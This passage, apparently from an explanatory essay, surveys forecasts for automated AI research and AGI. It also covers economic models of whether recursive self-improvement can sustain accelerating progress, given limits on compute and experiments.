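- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI that can do all the company's AI research, with research taste equal to that of the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** an AI that is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher is ahead of the median one.
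- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. By August, their dates had moved slightly earlier. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

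In August AI Futures Project also published a simpler method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of about May 2028.

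The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimate their own uplift at 4. With that figure and the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derives from the company's surveys, the calculation gives mid-2027.

Two other methods, one based on revenue and one on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, though the same person chose the inputs to all three. Each forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so anyone who thinks governments might do so should expect later dates.

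The order of these milestones doesn't establish the necessity claim, even though machines take over AI research before any machine is an AGI. AI research is a cognitive task, so a machine that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can presumably do it. The definition of TED-AI therefore already places TED-AI no earlier than the ability to automate research. The model also calculates general ability from research ability, using what the group calls a very rough translation. And it counts chips and human labour among the causes of progress, so AI's help isn't the only way to reach AGI. AGI "needs" that help only in the weakest sense, which is that it comes sooner with it.

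### Forecasts from the laboratories

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts self-improvement directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Because this is a forecast of an ability, it could come true even if the company with such a system still employed researchers, and the successor need not be much better than the system that built it.

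OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs the company, described this as an internal goal in October 2025 and said OpenAI might fail completely to meet it. A target date also differs from a median forecast, because a company may aim for a date it has a 20% chance of meeting to get people to work harder.

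OpenAI's president believes the company has already reached AGI, so he puts AGI first and the automated researcher about eighteen months later. Kokotajlo puts the automated researcher first and AGI last. They could agree about every system companies will build between now and 2030 and still put the two milestones in opposite orders, because Kokotajlo's bar for AGI is much higher.

### Dates for AGI

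Forecasts of AGI alone differ by decades, again partly because definitions vary. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project describes, the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has questions on two kinds of AGI. In late July 2026, its forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The 2032 question requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, answer a wide range of exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from its instructions.

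*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its panel of experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was 2047. Combined with the 80% chance, the experts' median year implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

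AI research is one of those occupations. Under both the institute's definition and the definition of TED-AI, a machine can't be an AGI until it is very good at AI research, so nobody who uses either definition can put AGI clearly before that ability. Metaculus's definitions leave the order open. A system could pass every test and still be a poor researcher, while an excellent automated researcher could fail because it couldn't build the car. Someone who accepts both 60% by 2028 for Clark's successor-builder and October 2032 for AGI is therefore making a substantive claim about the order that contradicts the high-bar prerequisite claim.

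### Self-improvement as one path beyond AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, starts at AGI, where most of these forecasts stop, and examines how AI might get from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI roughly as the ability of the median human at most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times as fast.

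Recursive self-improvement is one of four paths in the report. The others are more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of AGIs working together. All four can happen at once. Each year, better chips have given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips has grown about 2.5 times, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A company with one AGI could run an enormous number of copies, which might be superintelligent as a group even if none of them redesigned itself.

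This applies the separate-routes view to the stage after AGI, and a forecaster who accepts it shouldn't make the date of superintelligence depend entirely on a seed AI. But the paths partly overlap, because the threefold gain in algorithms comes from research, and AI is doing more and more of that research.

The report also uses "recursive" in a broad sense. It calls changes to code and chip design genetic, by analogy with evolution, and changes to the stock of data and tools memetic. AlphaZero's self-play counts as memetic improvement, though by Yudkowsky's distinction it is only weak self-improvement. Someone who counts self-play can say that recursive self-improvement (RSI) began years ago, even though no system has yet redesigned itself without people, which is what a stricter definition requires. A forecast date for RSI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition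 she is using.

The report gives no date for this path. It says that researchers have no historical precedent on which to base a forecast, and that the process could explode, taper off quickly, or do anything in between.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Whether self-improvement explodes or tapers off depends on its returns, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains, and can reinvest, when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His main evidence for high returns was human evolution, since natural selection doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time or effort for each further improvement to the hominid brain. But natural selection didn't get better at improving brains as brains improved, as he had pointed out in 2002, so the fossil record shows how hard brains were to improve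 from outside, but not how well a brain could improve itself.

Economists have since tried to estimate the returns. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

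Their basic condition is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, A has doubled.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A is increasing.
- C is the capability of the AI.
- ε(Y, X) is an elasticity, the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1%.

The threshold is 1 because A's growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so the growth rate goes up if a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%. The term ε(Ȧ, A) covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so researchers have had to put in more and more effort to keep progress steady. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found that this term is below 1 on its own. The product adds the effect of feedback, in which better algorithms make an AI more capable and a more capable AI finds better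 algorithms.

To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort, or R. The condition then becomes

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The part in square brackets is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so the calculation sets the return at 1. It uses 6.5 for ε(C, A), on a scale where the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for every tenfold gain in efficiency. The remaining term, ε(R, C), is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

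Nobody has properly measured how much each extra point in a model's score raises researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had almost no effect on programmers' productivity. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplies productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration by themselves, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

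At 9%, one extra point on the index raises research effort by 9%, which eventually makes algorithms 9% more efficient. That efficiency gain adds about 0.6 of a point, which is a rough estimate of r in the earlier model of improvements that lead to further improvements. In that model, the improvements die away if r is below 1.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not reliable. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. If that estimate replaces the threefold figure and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold,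 which would raise the threshold again.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the gain from the latest point may be larger. Under AI Futures Project's assumption about uplift, and with the index rising by 15 points a year, the gain per point approaches a limit as uplift grows. That limit is 11 or 12% if the doubling time is 5 months, which is still too low, and 16 or 17% if it is 3.5 months, which is just enough. These figures overstate the loop's strength, because coding is only part of research. A six-week disagreement about the doubling time, based largely on what employees say about their own productivity, therefore changes the answer.

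### Acceleration without general intelligence

The AI in this loop has to be good at improving algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow kind, which helps with AI research, and a broad kind, which matters to the rest of the economy. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithmic progress accelerates. AI could get better and better at optimising its own training, and at related work where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while its ability to run a hospital improved slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all kinds of work.

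A forecaster who accepts this needs one date for the start of a self-sustaining loop and another for AGI, and can't assume that AGI will follow the loop within a year or two. AGI may come that soon if the narrow system discovers something with wide uses, such as a way for models to keep learning efficiently after training.

Acceleration may also be temporary, because by Amdahl's law the gains run out if AI can improve only part of the work. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double.

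### Limits of computing power and experiments

The main objection to a rapid loop is that research needs experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use now would spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

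The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. AI Futures Project builds its model around this idea. In the model, faster coding matters less as AI projects run short of computing power for experiments. A very fast takeoff then usually depends on what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, the explosion stalls until the projects get more chips.

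Nobody knows how fast research taste will improve, and the forecasts are very sensitive to it. According to the AI Futures Project, when Lifland changed only the rate of improvement in Kokotajlo's version of the model, from 3.0 to his own 2.1, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. He has since raised his figure to 2.3 based on an unpublished test. In August the group also began to account for the time it takes to retrain a model with each new algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

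Another objection is that automated researchers could discover better algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them in the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the algorithmic progress of recent years has mostly helped very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 because T is still 10.

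They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, people and machines would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of existing chips. This is plausible, but no company has had to try it.

Revenue from more capable AI can also buy more computing power, which makes AI more capable still. This loop runs through the economy and can continue even if algorithms stop improving. It is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres, and it depends on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
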